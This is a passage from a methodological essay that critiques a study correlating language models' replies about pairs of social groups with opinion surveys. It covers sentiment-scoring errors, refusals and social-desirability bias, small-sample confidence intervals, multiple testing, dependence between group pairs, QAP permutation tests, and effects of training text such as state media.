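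*Migration Reframed?* (2023) found direct evidence of the mismatch on a related subject, migration to Europe. It used VADER to score tweets, including replies that people had labelled by stance, and found no clear relationship between the scores and the labels. The researchers had translated the tweets into English, which may have added errors, though they cite earlier work that found the loss acceptable. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in posts about health, where VADER could not reliably distinguish endorsing a claim from rejecting it or merely reporting it. This weakness is relevant to the group-pair test because nearly every answer in it is a report of what other people feel.

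*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides a harder test with 480 short texts, many of which convey an emotion through events without naming it. VADER's median score had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions. It was −0.45 for amazement and −0.19 for admiration, but slightly above zero for rage, grief and loathing. VADER was scoring words for events, such as "withdrawal", "violations" and "death". The texts were purposely written without the words VADER does best on, and chatbots do use words like "respect" and "resentment", so errors in the group-pair test were probably less extreme. The result still shows that a VADER score can depend more on the events in a text than on the feeling it conveys.

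The name of a group can itself change a sentence's sentiment score. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) put different terms for people into otherwise neutral sentences. VADER gave lower scores to the sentences that mentioned disabled people, and the lowest to those with terms such as "depression". Names of nationalities or religions may not have this effect, since most are less likely to also mean something bad. Researchers can easily check by scoring the same neutral sentence with each name in turn.

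The 2024 paper also doesn't make it entirely clear which software produced which numbers. The main text names VADER, but the captions of two appendix figures, which show GPT-4's scores for every religious and racial pair, name TweetNLP, a set of neural networks for analysing social media posts. The results section refers to "sentiment classifiers" in the plural. The 45 correlations presumably come from VADER, and the captions may be left over from an earlier draft. But if the figures do show TweetNLP's scores, readers can't use them to check how the VADER correlations for religion and race came about.

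The researchers don't report checking whether the scores agree with human readers of the same replies. If they had shown such agreement, these problems would matter much less. Later work on attitudes toward social groups has been more careful about relying on one tool. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of social media posts about groups such as Black and White or gay and straight people, provides scores from VADER and two tools that work differently. Its creators checked how consistent the three were on 60,551 posts. Agreement doesn't prove that the tools are right, since all three might miss a stance, but disagreement would suggest that some of the scores are wrong.

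### Whether the answers express the rater group's feelings

Even if a tool that measured sentiment perfectly replaced VADER, the test would still need the model's replies to describe how the rater group feels. A tuned model may instead refuse, or explain that it is wrong to generalise about millions of people. Tanaka and colleagues knew that recent models avoid direct answers, but they don't report how many replies were refusals or how they treated them. If they scored refusals like any other reply, they counted the sentiment of a refusal as the rater group's feeling.

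The effect of disclaimers on the average depends on their wording. A disclaimer about treating everyone with respect will probably get a positive score. If half of a pair's 18 replies are disclaimers that each score +0.6, and the other half describe cool feelings and each score −0.2, the average is +0.2. A second pair with 18 direct replies that each score +0.2 has the same average, so the average doesn't distinguish the cool pair from the mildly warm one.

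A refusal can also lower the score, since even a polite apology may be scored as negative, as in the example from Hu and colleagues. If a model apologises mostly when asked about groups with a history of conflict, those pairs will score low, and many of them will also be low in the survey. The correlation would then be real but would come from developers' judgement about which subjects are delicate. To tell whether refusals explain the correlation, we need the refusal rate for each pair and the correlation without the refusals.

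Models that do answer may lean toward what sounds acceptable. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, measured this with ten questions from the ANES. They gave three models 5,441 personas based on the survey's respondents, then compared the models' answers with the real ones. For the nine questions where they could identify a more socially approved answer, they calculated how much further the models leaned toward it than people did, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the largest possible gap.

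All three models leaned toward the approved answer on average, by 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. The gap varied widely by question. For GPT-4.1-mini, it was 0.43 on racial diversity, 0.05 on gun regulation and slightly negative on gender roles.

That unevenness matters more for a correlation than the average does. Adding the same warmth to every pair would not affect the correlation, but adding a lot to pairs that developers consider sensitive and little to the rest would change the order of the pairs. This study asked about policies and social issues, so it can't show how much warmth a model adds to a given pair, but its results make it doubtful that the amount is constant.

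Chapala and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. The most dependable change was to ask in the third person what "this respondent" would think, leaving the rest of the wording the same. This reduced the average size of the gap by about a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, but did not reliably reduce it for Llama-3.1-70B. On racial diversity, GPT-4.1-mini's gap fell from 0.43 to 0.30, which is still a large error. Reversing the wording of questions gave unstable results. GPT-4.1-mini's bias got worse when a preamble asked for honest answers and promised not to judge them, which is standard practice with human respondents.

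The researchers offer several explanations for the effect of the third person. The model may be less inclined to agree with the user or to behave as if someone is evaluating it. It may also switch from playing a character to predicting what a population would answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't fully separate social approval from political leaning, because the socially approved answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions.

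The group-pair test already used third-person questions about the rater group, which is a strength. But another result from Chapala and colleagues is evidence against the premise that models contain information about how particular groups feel. Of the eight traits in their personas, only ideology and party substantially reproduced the differences between the corresponding real groups. Every other trait, including race, contributed about a tenth as much. A model can produce fluent paragraphs about Black and Asian Americans even if it lacks information about how the two groups differ.

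### The best reply on the authors' behalf

A defender of the 2024 paper could accept nearly all of this and answer that such errors usually make agreement look weaker than it is. If VADER misscores replies at random, the noise in its scores pulls their correlation with the survey toward zero. Suppose the feelings described in the replies correlate at 0.8 with the survey, and VADER's scores correlate at 0.5 with those feelings. If VADER's errors are unrelated to the survey, its scores will correlate with the survey at 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. On this view, a nationality correlation of 0.62 from such a crude tool suggests that the feelings in the replies match the poll even more closely.

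The defender can add that averaging 18 replies to six different questions removes some of the noise, and that all five models gave positive correlations for nationality with each of the three sets of questions. These 15 correlations are the best evidence in the paper, but they are not independent, because they all use the same pairs and poll, the mixed questions overlap with the other two sets, and Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

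The reply succeeds only if the errors are unrelated to the survey, and the pairs about Russia give reason to doubt that. Russia is the target in six of the 42 nationality pairs. The model's replies about Russians are likely to mention wars, sanctions or political disputes, and words for such things lower a VADER score whoever the rater is. People in several of the surveyed countries probably also disliked Russia in 2022. The score and the poll would then agree on these pairs, which would raise the correlation even if the replies contained no information about how the French, the Thais or the Chinese in particular feel.

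The reply therefore supports a modest conclusion, that the text these models produced about a pair of nationalities was related to how the rater group answered the poll. It doesn't establish that the models' replies expressed the group's feelings, because the correlation could come from the topics the replies mentioned. A few hours of reading could have largely settled this. People who had not seen the poll could have read a sample of the replies and judged how warm a feeling each one attributed to the rater group, and their judgements could have replaced VADER's scores.

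### What later studies add

No one appears to have repeated the test on the same pairs with models from 2025 or 2026. The most similar later studies change either the question or the criterion.

Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, also put two groups into every prompt. They told a model to be, for example, a White person, described something that had happened to a Black person, such as a series of job rejections, and asked how strongly the Black person felt a given emotion. They used 6,050 real descriptions and groups defined by race, nationality or religion. The model answered with a number, usually from 0 to 100, so the study needed no sentiment software.

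The researchers averaged the numbers for each pair and measured how much higher the averages were when both people belonged to the same group. They expressed this gap in standard deviations of the pair averages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 1.73 for race, 2.40 for nationality and 1.97 for religion. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it was 0.66, 0.33 and −0.19, and the last figure is within the range expected by chance. With a different persona prompt that more explicitly instructed the larger model to stay in its role, the gap for religion became −1.20, meaning that the personas attributed stronger emotions to people of other religions than to people of their own.

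A persona's answers can therefore depend on which groups the prompt pairs, as they must if they are to track attitudes between groups. But Hou and colleagues did not compare the answers with a poll. Their score contrasts a group's own members with everyone else, so it can't show whether a model's answers reflect which outsiders the group likes better. The 2024 test, by contrast, compared only groups' views of other groups. The personas' answers in Hou and colleagues' study also changed with the persona's wording, which is a reason for caution about replacing questions about groups with persona prompts.

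*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) does compare models with public opinion, but it uses languages instead of personas and covers public views of only one target, Russia. It measures how far models' output in different languages leans toward Russia or Ukraine, and matches the languages to countries. In countries where the matching language's output leaned more toward Russia, the public tended to view Russia more favourably. Differences in popularity between targets could produce such a pattern in the 2024 test, but not here, because the target is always Russia.

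However, a language is only a rough stand-in for a rater group, because countries that share one presumably get similar scores even when their publics differ widely. Across 41 donor countries, the lean also correlated at −0.707 with the aid their governments had allocated to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies. Models may therefore have picked up the position of a country's government or news media, which often resembles public opinion but can differ from it. The researchers did not calibrate their index, so this study doesn't test level error either.

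### Where the other premises can break

The premise that the correlations are reliable is weakest for race, which has only 12 pairs. For nationality and religion, it is also weaker than the p-values suggest, because pairs that share a rater group or a target group are not independent. For example, six of the 42 nationality pairs concern Russians. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that the race results have high p-values and attribute this to the small number of pairs, but they don't discuss the dependence between pairs.

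A reliable correlation could still have a cause other than absorbed attitudes. A model's output might reflect only which targets are popular with nearly everyone, or it might repeat polls in its training data. Pew published its race results in 2019, four years before the first of the five models was released, so the training data could have included them.

The authors tested three kinds of group in English and write that broader conclusions would require more languages and more groups. In their table, GPT-4 had the highest correlation of the five models for nationality but the second lowest for religion, so a model's good result for one kind of group doesn't guarantee a good result for another. Applying the finding to current models would be even riskier, because developers have since changed both what the models learn and how they answer questions about social groups.

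## How much a small set of group pairs can show

Over the 12 race pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to the mixed questions correlated with Pew's averages at 0.557. Another 12 pairs would have given a different figure, perhaps a very different one. Most people who cite such a result care about the true correlation, meaning the one the model would reach over a very large number of similar pairs, and 12 pairs are too few to estimate it precisely.

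### How wide the intervals are

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Correlations need a special method because they can't go above 1, so the error around a high correlation is lopsided. Ronald Fisher's solution was to stretch the scale near its ends:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

Here r is the observed correlation and ln is the natural logarithm. On the stretched scale, chance errors follow a roughly normal curve with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(N − 3), where N is the number of pairs. For 0.557 from 12 pairs, the calculation goes like this:

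1. Converting 0.557 gives z = 0.628.
2. The standard error is 1 ÷ √9, or 0.333. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 0.653.
3. The interval on the stretched scale runs from −0.025 to 1.282.
4. Converting the two ends back into correlations gives −0.02 and 0.86.

The same steps give these intervals for other results with the mixed questions:

| Model and kind of group | Pairs | Correlation | 95% interval |
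|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, race | 12 | 0.557 | −0.02 to 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, religion | 36 | 0.470 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| GPT-4, religion | 36 | 0.149 | −0.19 to 0.45 |
| GPT-4, nationality | 42 | 0.624 | 0.39 to 0.78 |

The race result is compatible with no relationship and with a very close one. Its interval contains GPT-4's entire interval for nationality, so these figures can't show that models do better on nationality than on race. The two religion intervals also overlap, but that doesn't settle whether GPT-3.5 really beat GPT-4. Both models were tested on the same pairs, so a proper comparison would need the correlation between their scores. Still, small studies are poor at ranking models. According to Cohen's *A Power Primer*, a researcher with two separate samples needs 177 cases in each to have a good chance of telling a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.62.

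"A good chance" here means 80%. A study's *power* is its probability of detecting a relationship of a given size. Researchers can also use Fisher's scale to calculate how many pairs a study needs for 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold. They divide 2.80 by the z value of the correlation they hope to detect, square the result and add 3. A true correlation of 0.5 has a z of 0.549, so detecting it takes about 29 independent pairs. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Cohen's table, which is based on a slightly different calculation, lists 28 and 85.

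With 12 pairs, the power is about 38% if the true correlation is 0.5 and 15% if it is 0.3, so the lack of a significant result for race is no evidence that the models failed to track public opinion. With so few pairs, the observed correlation must be at least 0.576 to reach p < 0.05. If the true correlation were 0.3, any significant positive result would therefore be at least 1.9 times too large.

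Some researchers avoid such formulas by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the pairs they already have and measuring how much the correlation varies. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which covers language models' benchmark scores rather than correlations with surveys, found that bootstrap intervals also do badly on small data sets. It recommends Bayesian methods and conventional methods better suited to small samples. No method of calculation can provide data on groups that the study left out.

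### Forty-five tests at once

Even if no model's scores were related to the surveys, we would expect two or three of the 45 correlations in the 2024 test to have p-values below 0.05. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* gives the chance of at least one false positive in c independent tests as 1 − (1 − 0.05)^c, which is 90% for 45 tests.

Tanaka and colleagues got 22 p-values below 0.05, far more than the two or three expected by chance. The simplest correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Dividing 0.05 by 45 gives 0.0011, and ten of the correlations pass. Nine are for nationality, from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the larger Llama 2. The tenth is GPT-3.5's result for religion on the open questions, which barely passes with a p-value of 0.00105.

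Holm's method is less strict but protects equally well against false positives. *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* describes it step by step. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 45, the next with 0.05 ÷ 44, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Here the eleventh p-value, 0.0022, exceeds its threshold of 0.0014, so the same ten remain significant.

Both methods are probably too strict here, because the 45 tests overlap heavily, with the mixed scores reusing replies from the other two sets of questions. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* deals with this situation, where researchers try several analyses of one loosely defined hypothesis. With the minP adjustment, a researcher shuffles the data many times, reruns every analysis on each shuffled version and records the smallest p-value each time. She then checks how often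 these are at least as small as the smallest one from the real data. Analyses that overlap in the real data also overlap in the shuffled data, so if the 45 tests amount to only ten or so separate ones, she corrects for about ten rather than 45.

Tanaka and colleagues rightly published all 45 results, which lets readers make these corrections. Readers can't do so if they are given only the highest result, GPT-4's 0.65 for nationality on the open questions. But the corrections all start from the published p-values, which have a more basic fault.

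### Why pairs that share a group are not separate evidence

These are the 12 averages that the models had to match for race, from Pew Research Center's 2019 survey:

| Rater group | White target | Black target | Hispanic target | Asian target | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | – | 67 | 67 | 70 | 68.0 |
| Black | 66 | – | 73 | 72 | 70.3 |
| Hispanic | 70 | 71 | – | 72 | 71.0 |
| Asian | 64 | 62 | 66 | – | 64.0 |
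| Average received | 66.7 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 71.3 | 68.3 |

A program that prints 0 whenever the rater group is Asian and 1 otherwise would correlate with the 12 averages at 0.75, higher than any of the 15 race correlations that the language models achieved. The ordinary test, which Tanaka and colleagues ran with the software library SciPy, gives this correlation a p-value of about 0.005. But the program encodes only which of the four rater groups gives the coolest ratings, and a random guess would get that right one time in four. The p-value is much lower than that because the test counts the three pairs with Asian raters as three separate successes.

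Political scientists have the same difficulty with pairs of countries. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (Carlson, Incerti and Aronow, 2021) gives the example of trade between the US and the UK and between the US and France. Anything that changes the American economy affects both figures. If each figure has a variance of 4 and the two are independent, their average has a variance of 2. If the shared American influence gives them a covariance of 2, the variance of the average is 3, and a researcher who ignores that influence will overestimate the precision of the average.

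Carlson and colleagues recalculated the results of articles that a leading journal had published over six years, allowing for dependence between pairs that share a country. On average, the published standard errors were about half as large as they should have been, although 67% of the significant findings remained significant. If we double the standard error for GPT-4's nationality correlation as a rough guess at the correction, its interval widens from 0.39–0.78 to 0.10–0.88 but still excludes zero. With the same doubling, the interval for the larger Llama 2's nationality correlation of 0.53 would include zero.

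The error can be much larger than a factor of two. In *Sensitivity of MRQAP Tests to Collinearity and Autocorrelation Conditions*, Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders (2007) cite simulations in which ordinary tests on moderately dependent pairs often produced false positives more than 50% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Adding pairs without adding groups may help very little. In *Asymptotic theory for the quadratic assignment procedure*, Shi and Ding (2024) work through a case in which each pair's value is the sum of a value for each of its two members. The correlation between two unrelated sets of such pair values has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of members. A hundred groups form 4,950 pairs if order doesn't matter. Treating those pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.014, but in this case it is about 0.1, the same as for a hundred independent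 observations.

*Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) introduces a correction for pairs that share a member, which also covers ordered pairs such as A toward B and B toward A. Carlson and colleagues warn that this kind of correction can be unreliable in small samples, and four groups is a very small sample.

### Splitting a rating into its parts

To see how much separate information the 12 averages contain, we can split each one into parts. Psychologists do this with the *social relations model*, which David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s for people who rate one another:

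rating = overall mean + rater effect + target effect + pair-specific part

The *rater effect* is how warm a rater group is toward all other groups on average. The *target effect* is how warmly all other groups rate a target on average. The *pair-specific part* is what remains of one group's rating of another after removing both effects. Kenny (2020) argues in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception* that researchers who don't separate these parts sometimes reach mistaken conclusions.

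The averages in the table's margins differ slightly from the rater and target effects because the own-group cells are empty. Asian Americans look especially popular, at 71.3, partly because they gave the lowest ratings on average and did not rate themselves. To adjust for this with four groups, let r be the sum of the three ratings a group gave, minus 205 (three times the overall mean), and let c be the sum of the three it received, minus 205. The rater effect is (3r + c) ÷ 8 and the target effect is (r + 3c) ÷ 8. For Asian Americans, r is −13 and c is +9.

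| Group | Rater effect | Target effect |
|---|---|---|
| White | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Black | +1.63 | −1.13 |
| Hispanic | +3.13 | +1.38 |
| Asian | −3.75 | +1.75 |

Asian respondents' predicted rating of Black Americans is therefore 68.33 − 3.75 − 1.13, or about 63.5. The actual average is 62, so the pair-specific part is about −1.5. Asian respondents were slightly cooler toward Black Americans than we would expect from their general coolness and other groups' ratings of Black Americans. They rated their own group 77, while White respondents rated theirs 72, so they weren't simply using lower numbers for everyone.

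The squared distances of the averages from 68.3 add up to 134.7. Differences between rater groups account for 90.0 of that, or 67%, and differences between target groups account for another 20%. The remaining 17.4, or 13%, is specific to particular pairs of rater and target groups.

Because of this split, a model can correlate highly with these 12 numbers without capturing anything specific to a pair. A model that reproduced only the four rater averages would score 0.82. A model that reproduced every pair-specific part exactly, but no differences between groups in warmth or popularity, would score 0.36, which is far from significant with 12 pairs. Yet the pair-specific part is what makes a question about two groups different from a question about one.

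The 13% describes these 12 averages, but it is too low as an estimate for groups in general, because the fitted rater and target effects capture some of the pair-specific variation by chance. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* explains the correction, which subtracts a fraction of the pair-specific variance from the variance of the rater and target effects. Applied to Pew's numbers, it raises the pair-specific share to about 27%. That figure is very uncertain because only five of the 12 numbers are still free to vary after fitting the mean and the effects.

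### What the twelve averages can test

Some of the pair-specific part must be sampling error. The margin of error for the 332 Asian respondents implies an effective sample of about 146. Individual ratings of Black Americans had an estimated standard deviation of 25 to 28 points, based on the share of respondents in each band of the thermometer. That makes the margin of error for the average of 62 a little over 4 points, about three times the size of the pair-specific part of −1.5.

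The comparison is a bit too pessimistic because some of the error cancels out. If the sample of Asian respondents included too many people who rate everyone coldly, all three of their average ratings would fall together, and the rater effect would absorb the fall. How much cancels depends on how strongly people's ratings of different groups correlate, which Pew's published averages don't show. If the ratings were uncorrelated, sampling error alone would produce about 10 of the 17.4, two-thirds of it from the Asian respondents. If they correlated at 0.7, it would produce about 3.

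Kenny advises measuring twice to separate error from a real pair-specific part. Pew had asked the same thermometer questions in March 2016 and again late that year, though it gives no separate 2016 results for Asian respondents. For the other three rater groups, we can check whether the pair-specific differences from 2019 also appear in 2016. In early 2019, for example, Black respondents rated Hispanic Americans 1 point above Asian Americans, while White respondents rated Hispanic Americans 3 points below Asian Americans. This 4-point difference can't come from rater or target effects, because both cancel out in the subtraction.

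| Pair-specific difference, in points | March 2016 | Late 2016 | Early 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more Black than White raters favoured Hispanic over Asian Americans | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| How much more Hispanic than Black raters favoured White over Asian Americans | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| How much more Hispanic than White raters favoured Black over Asian Americans | 2 | 3 | 2 |

All nine differences have the same sign as the others in their row, even though individual averages moved by as much as 7 points over the same period (Black respondents' rating of White Americans went from 69 to 62 and back up to 66). So there seems to be a real pair-specific pattern among these raters, though some of the same people probably answered more than once, because Pew uses a standing panel.

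The 12 averages can test whether a model's output reflects that Asian American raters were cooler than the other three groups and, to a lesser extent, which targets are more popular. They test the pair-specific part only weakly for White, Black and Hispanic raters, where a model would have to get differences of a few points right, and barely test it for Asian American raters.

The survey contains four more usable pairs. Pew also asked about Native Americans, whom White, Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents rated at 72, 77, 76 and 67. Tanaka and colleagues left out these pairs, perhaps because there was no Native American rater group, although they included Japanese, Russians and Muslims, who were also used only as targets. Including these pairs would raise the number of values free to vary from five to eight.

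### How the choice of pairs changes the correlation

A correlation depends on how widely the pairs differ as well as on how accurate the model is. Suppose a model's thermometer readings are typically 5 points off, with errors unrelated to the true values. On pairs whose survey averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, its correlation would be 0.89. Pew's 12 averages have a standard deviation of only 3.35, so the same model's correlation on them would be 0.56, almost exactly what GPT-3.5 got. This effect, called *restriction of range*, could reasonably explain a low correlation on race, but not on religion, where Pew's net views ranged from −76 to +43 and the models still did poorly.

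Conversely, researchers can raise a correlation by widening the range. The easiest way is to include groups' ratings of themselves, which in the 2019 survey were 72, 83, 81 and 77 for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents. With these four added, a program that prints 1 when rater and target are the same group and 0 otherwise has a correlation of 0.77 with the 16 averages. Tanaka and colleagues were right to leave these ratings out, because that correlation reflects only people's preference for their own group.

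Noise in either measurement lowers the correlation too. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variance that is not random error, and if the errors on the two sides are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(model's reliability × survey's reliability)

For the 12 race averages, the sampling errors estimated earlier imply a survey reliability of about 0.85, so even a perfect model would have an expected correlation of only 0.92 with the survey averages. If the model's scores, averaged over 18 replies, have a reliability of 0.7, the estimated true correlation is 0.72. This is the observed correlation of 0.557 divided by 0.77, the square root of 0.85 × 0.7.

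The correction that gives 0.72 must also be applied to the ends of the interval, which become −0.03 and 1.11, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The corrected estimate is higher but no more certain. The 0.7 used here for the model's reliability is only an assumption. A researcher who uses the formula should also measure that reliability, for instance by correlating scores from one half of the replies with scores from the other half.

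A quick check is to leave out one group at a time, both as rater and as target, and recalculate the correlation. For the program based only on Asian raters giving cool ratings, the correlation is 0.95 without White Americans, 0.82 without Black Americans and 0.80 without Hispanic Americans. Without Asian Americans, the program prints 1 for every remaining pair, so the correlation is undefined. A researcher has to report this worst result because the other three look excellent.

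Leaving out one racial group leaves only six pairs, but the larger sets keep enough pairs for this check to be useful. The nationality test still has 36 pairs without Russia and 30 without China, which is also a rater group. Tanaka and colleagues report no such check. It would quickly show when a result depends on a few groups, as Llama-3.1's persona correlation of 0.685 depended on two countries.

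### Shuffling whole groups

The *quadratic assignment procedure*, or QAP, is a significance test designed for data on pairs. It doesn't need a formula for the dependence between them. Dekker and colleagues describe it in roughly these steps:

1. Put the survey averages and the model's scores into two square tables, with the groups in the same order and the own-group cells blank.
2. Calculate the correlation between matching cells.
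3. Shuffle the group names in one table, so that each group's row and column move together.
4. Calculate the correlation again.
5. Repeat this for every possible order of the groups or, if there are too many, for 1,000 to 10,000 random ones.
6. Count the orders, including the original, whose correlation is at least as high as the real one. Their share of the total is the p-value.

If a shuffle swaps the names "Asian" and "White" in the model's table, for example, the model's score for Asian toward Black Americans is compared with Pew's figure for White toward Black Americans, which is 67. A rater group with three low scores keeps all three after the shuffle, under another name. *How To Test the Strength of Weak Ties Theory* (Borgatti and Feld, 1994) recommends the procedure for this reason, since ordinary tests assume independently sampled pairs.

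For the program that has information only about Asian raters, six of the 24 possible orders of the four groups keep its row of zeros with Asian Americans. Those six all give the same correlation of 0.75, and the other 18 give lower ones. The p-value is therefore 6 ÷ 24, or 0.25, compared with 0.005 from the ordinary test. The 0.25 matches the one-in-four chance of guessing the coolest group.

The number of groups also limits how small a p-value can be:

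| Groups | Possible orders | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.0014 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0002 |

With four groups, a model's result is significant only if the correct labels give a higher correlation than all 23 wrong arrangements. If one wrong arrangement does better, the p-value is at least 0.083. No race result could remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 15 race correlations, which would require a p-value of 0.0033 or less.

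The nationality and religion tests have six rater groups each, which gives 720 possible orders to compare against, more than the smaller tests allow. Their tables aren't square, because some groups appear only as targets. A researcher can shuffle the six rater groups and keep the target-only groups in place. Russia's column then stays in the same position in every shuffled table. If a model has merely learned to give Russia low scores, this doesn't count in its favor, because it improves the shuffled tables' results as much as the real table's.

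Shi and Ding point out that QAP tests whether two tables are independent, not whether their correlation is zero. Two tables can be related without being correlated, and the usual version of QAP may then give misleading p-values for the correlation. Shi and Ding recommend dividing the correlation by an estimate of its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled versions. This fixes the problem when there are many groups, but it is not guaranteed to work with four or six.

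A high p-value also doesn't show that a model fits. *A caveat on the use of the quadratic assignment procedure* (Krackhardt, 1992) criticises earlier researchers for treating a non-significant result as evidence that a simplified picture matched their data. It would be the same mistake here to call a model adequate because a test found no significant pattern in its errors across groups, since almost any model would pass that test with only 24 orders.

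Finally, shuffling names assumes that any group could equally well have had any other's place in the table. That is doubtful for countries, because neighbouring countries and countries with a common cultural ancestry tend to resemble each other. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) examines this problem. In its simulations, when location strongly influenced two otherwise unrelated variables, simple regressions found a false relationship up to 77% of the time. The paper also reanalysed 12 published cross-national correlations with better controls, and half of them became compatible with no relationship.

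The eight nationalities in the 2024 test may amount to fewer than eight independent cases, because Britain and the US share a language and much of their news, and China, Korea and Japan are neighbours with a long common history. QAP accounts for pairs that have a group in common, but it can't correct for shared history between groups.

### When there are no more groups to sample

Demanding more groups can seem unreasonable because US surveys usually distinguish only a few large racial and ethnic groups. The 12 pairs are all the pairs that four groups can form, not a random sample from a longer list, so a defender of the race result could say that a confidence interval for a hypothetical population of pairs is irrelevant.

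The defender is right if the claim is only that GPT-3.5's scores for these 12 pairs rose and fell with Pew's 2019 averages. In that case, 0.557 describes the complete set, and the remaining uncertainty comes from Pew's respondents and the randomness of the model's replies. A researcher can reduce both without adding groups, by using a larger survey and asking the model more often. An auditor who cares only about these four groups might reasonably settle for that claim.

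But hardly anyone wants the result for that purpose, since someone with Pew's averages for all 12 pairs doesn't need a model to estimate them. A model is useful when it can predict opinion about a pair that no survey has covered. For that use, the relevant interval is −0.02 to 0.86, which is probably too narrow given the dependence.

Even with a complete set of pairs, the scores could match public opinion by coincidence. Before concluding that they match because the model has absorbed attitudes between groups, we need to know how easily scores unrelated to those attitudes could match equally well. We can find out by shuffling the labels, without treating the pairs as a sample from a larger population.

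The set of groups also depends partly on how a survey defines them. Horowitz and colleagues count people as White, Black or Asian only if they are not Hispanic and identify with a single race, while Hispanic people can be of any race. Another survey could divide Asian Americans into Chinese, Indian, Filipino and other groups, which would give many more pairs to test if there were money for the interviews. The nationality test can't be defended as covering every group, because it included only eight of nearly 200 countries.

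## Other explanations for a positive correlation

Even if a larger test, with more groups and suitable statistics, showed that a model's scores for group pairs rise and fall with survey results, the correlation could have at least six explanations. Only some of them would justify trusting the model on a pair that no survey has covered.

| Source of the agreement | What it predicts | Observation that would set it apart |
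|---|---|---|
| Attitudes in ordinary text | Scores follow the tone of what people write, even about pairs that pollsters never asked about | Training the model on text with a different tone changes its scores |
| A published survey | Figures close to those published before training | Accuracy falls sharply on polls taken after training |
| General popularity of the targets | A target gets the same score whoever the rater is | Agreement disappears when only the rater varies |
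| Known conflicts and alliances | A toward B scores about the same as B toward A | The model misses one-sided feelings, and publics that disagree with their governments |
| English-language or Western views | Every rater group seems to share Western opinions of the targets | Scores for Thai raters match American ratings better than Thai ones |
| Frequency of mention | Groups that appear more often in text score higher (or lower) | Agreement disappears after controlling for how often each name appears |

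Several of these could contribute to the same correlation, so finding evidence for one doesn't exclude the others.

### Attitudes in the training text

As described earlier, training on partisan tweets made small models more hostile to an unnamed "they". Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment about a named country, reported in *State media control influences large language models*. They further trained separate copies of Llama 2 13B, an openly available 2023 model with very little Chinese in its training data, on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The sets were news articles scripted by the Chinese government, unscripted articles from state-controlled media that were similar in topic, year and length, and a random selection of other web pages.

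The researchers gave every version of the model the same English-language tuning, then asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the retrained model's answer with that of a version trained without the extra Chinese documents, and chose the one more favourable to the government. If the extra training made no difference, each version would win about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model won almost 80% of the comparisons in Chinese.

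The other two sets also made the model more favourable, but less so. Because the unscripted articles covered similar topics, the subject matter alone can't explain the extra effect of the scripted ones. The change was obvious in some answers. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy.

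This experiment is causal evidence that text can change a model's answers, because the researchers controlled which text each version received. The size of the effect may be different in commercial models. The Chinese documents came at the end of pre-training, when examples tend to have more influence, and the researchers don't know how closely this resembles commercial training.

Other evidence suggests that commercial models have picked up the same material. When Waight and colleagues gave them the first half of phrases typical of Chinese state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% nearly word for word. On questions about China, human judges who didn't know the original language of GPT-3.5's answers found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they favoured the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

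The experiment changed the model's answers with government scripts, not with the opinions of the Chinese public, and for a pollster that difference matters as much as the effect. The researchers also studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports that the team repeated the test on current models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this tendency.

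A model can learn the attitudes in its training text without learning the public's. Attitudes in state media may still match public opinion, since state media presumably persuade some of their readers. To find out which one a model reflects, researchers would need cases where public opinion differs from state media, and a survey that people felt safe answering honestly.

### Surveys in the training text

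If a model has memorised a survey, it should do unusually well on that survey. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* They asked sixteen models to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a survey question, and expressed each model's accuracy as a number of real respondents. A model is worth 100 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 100 people.

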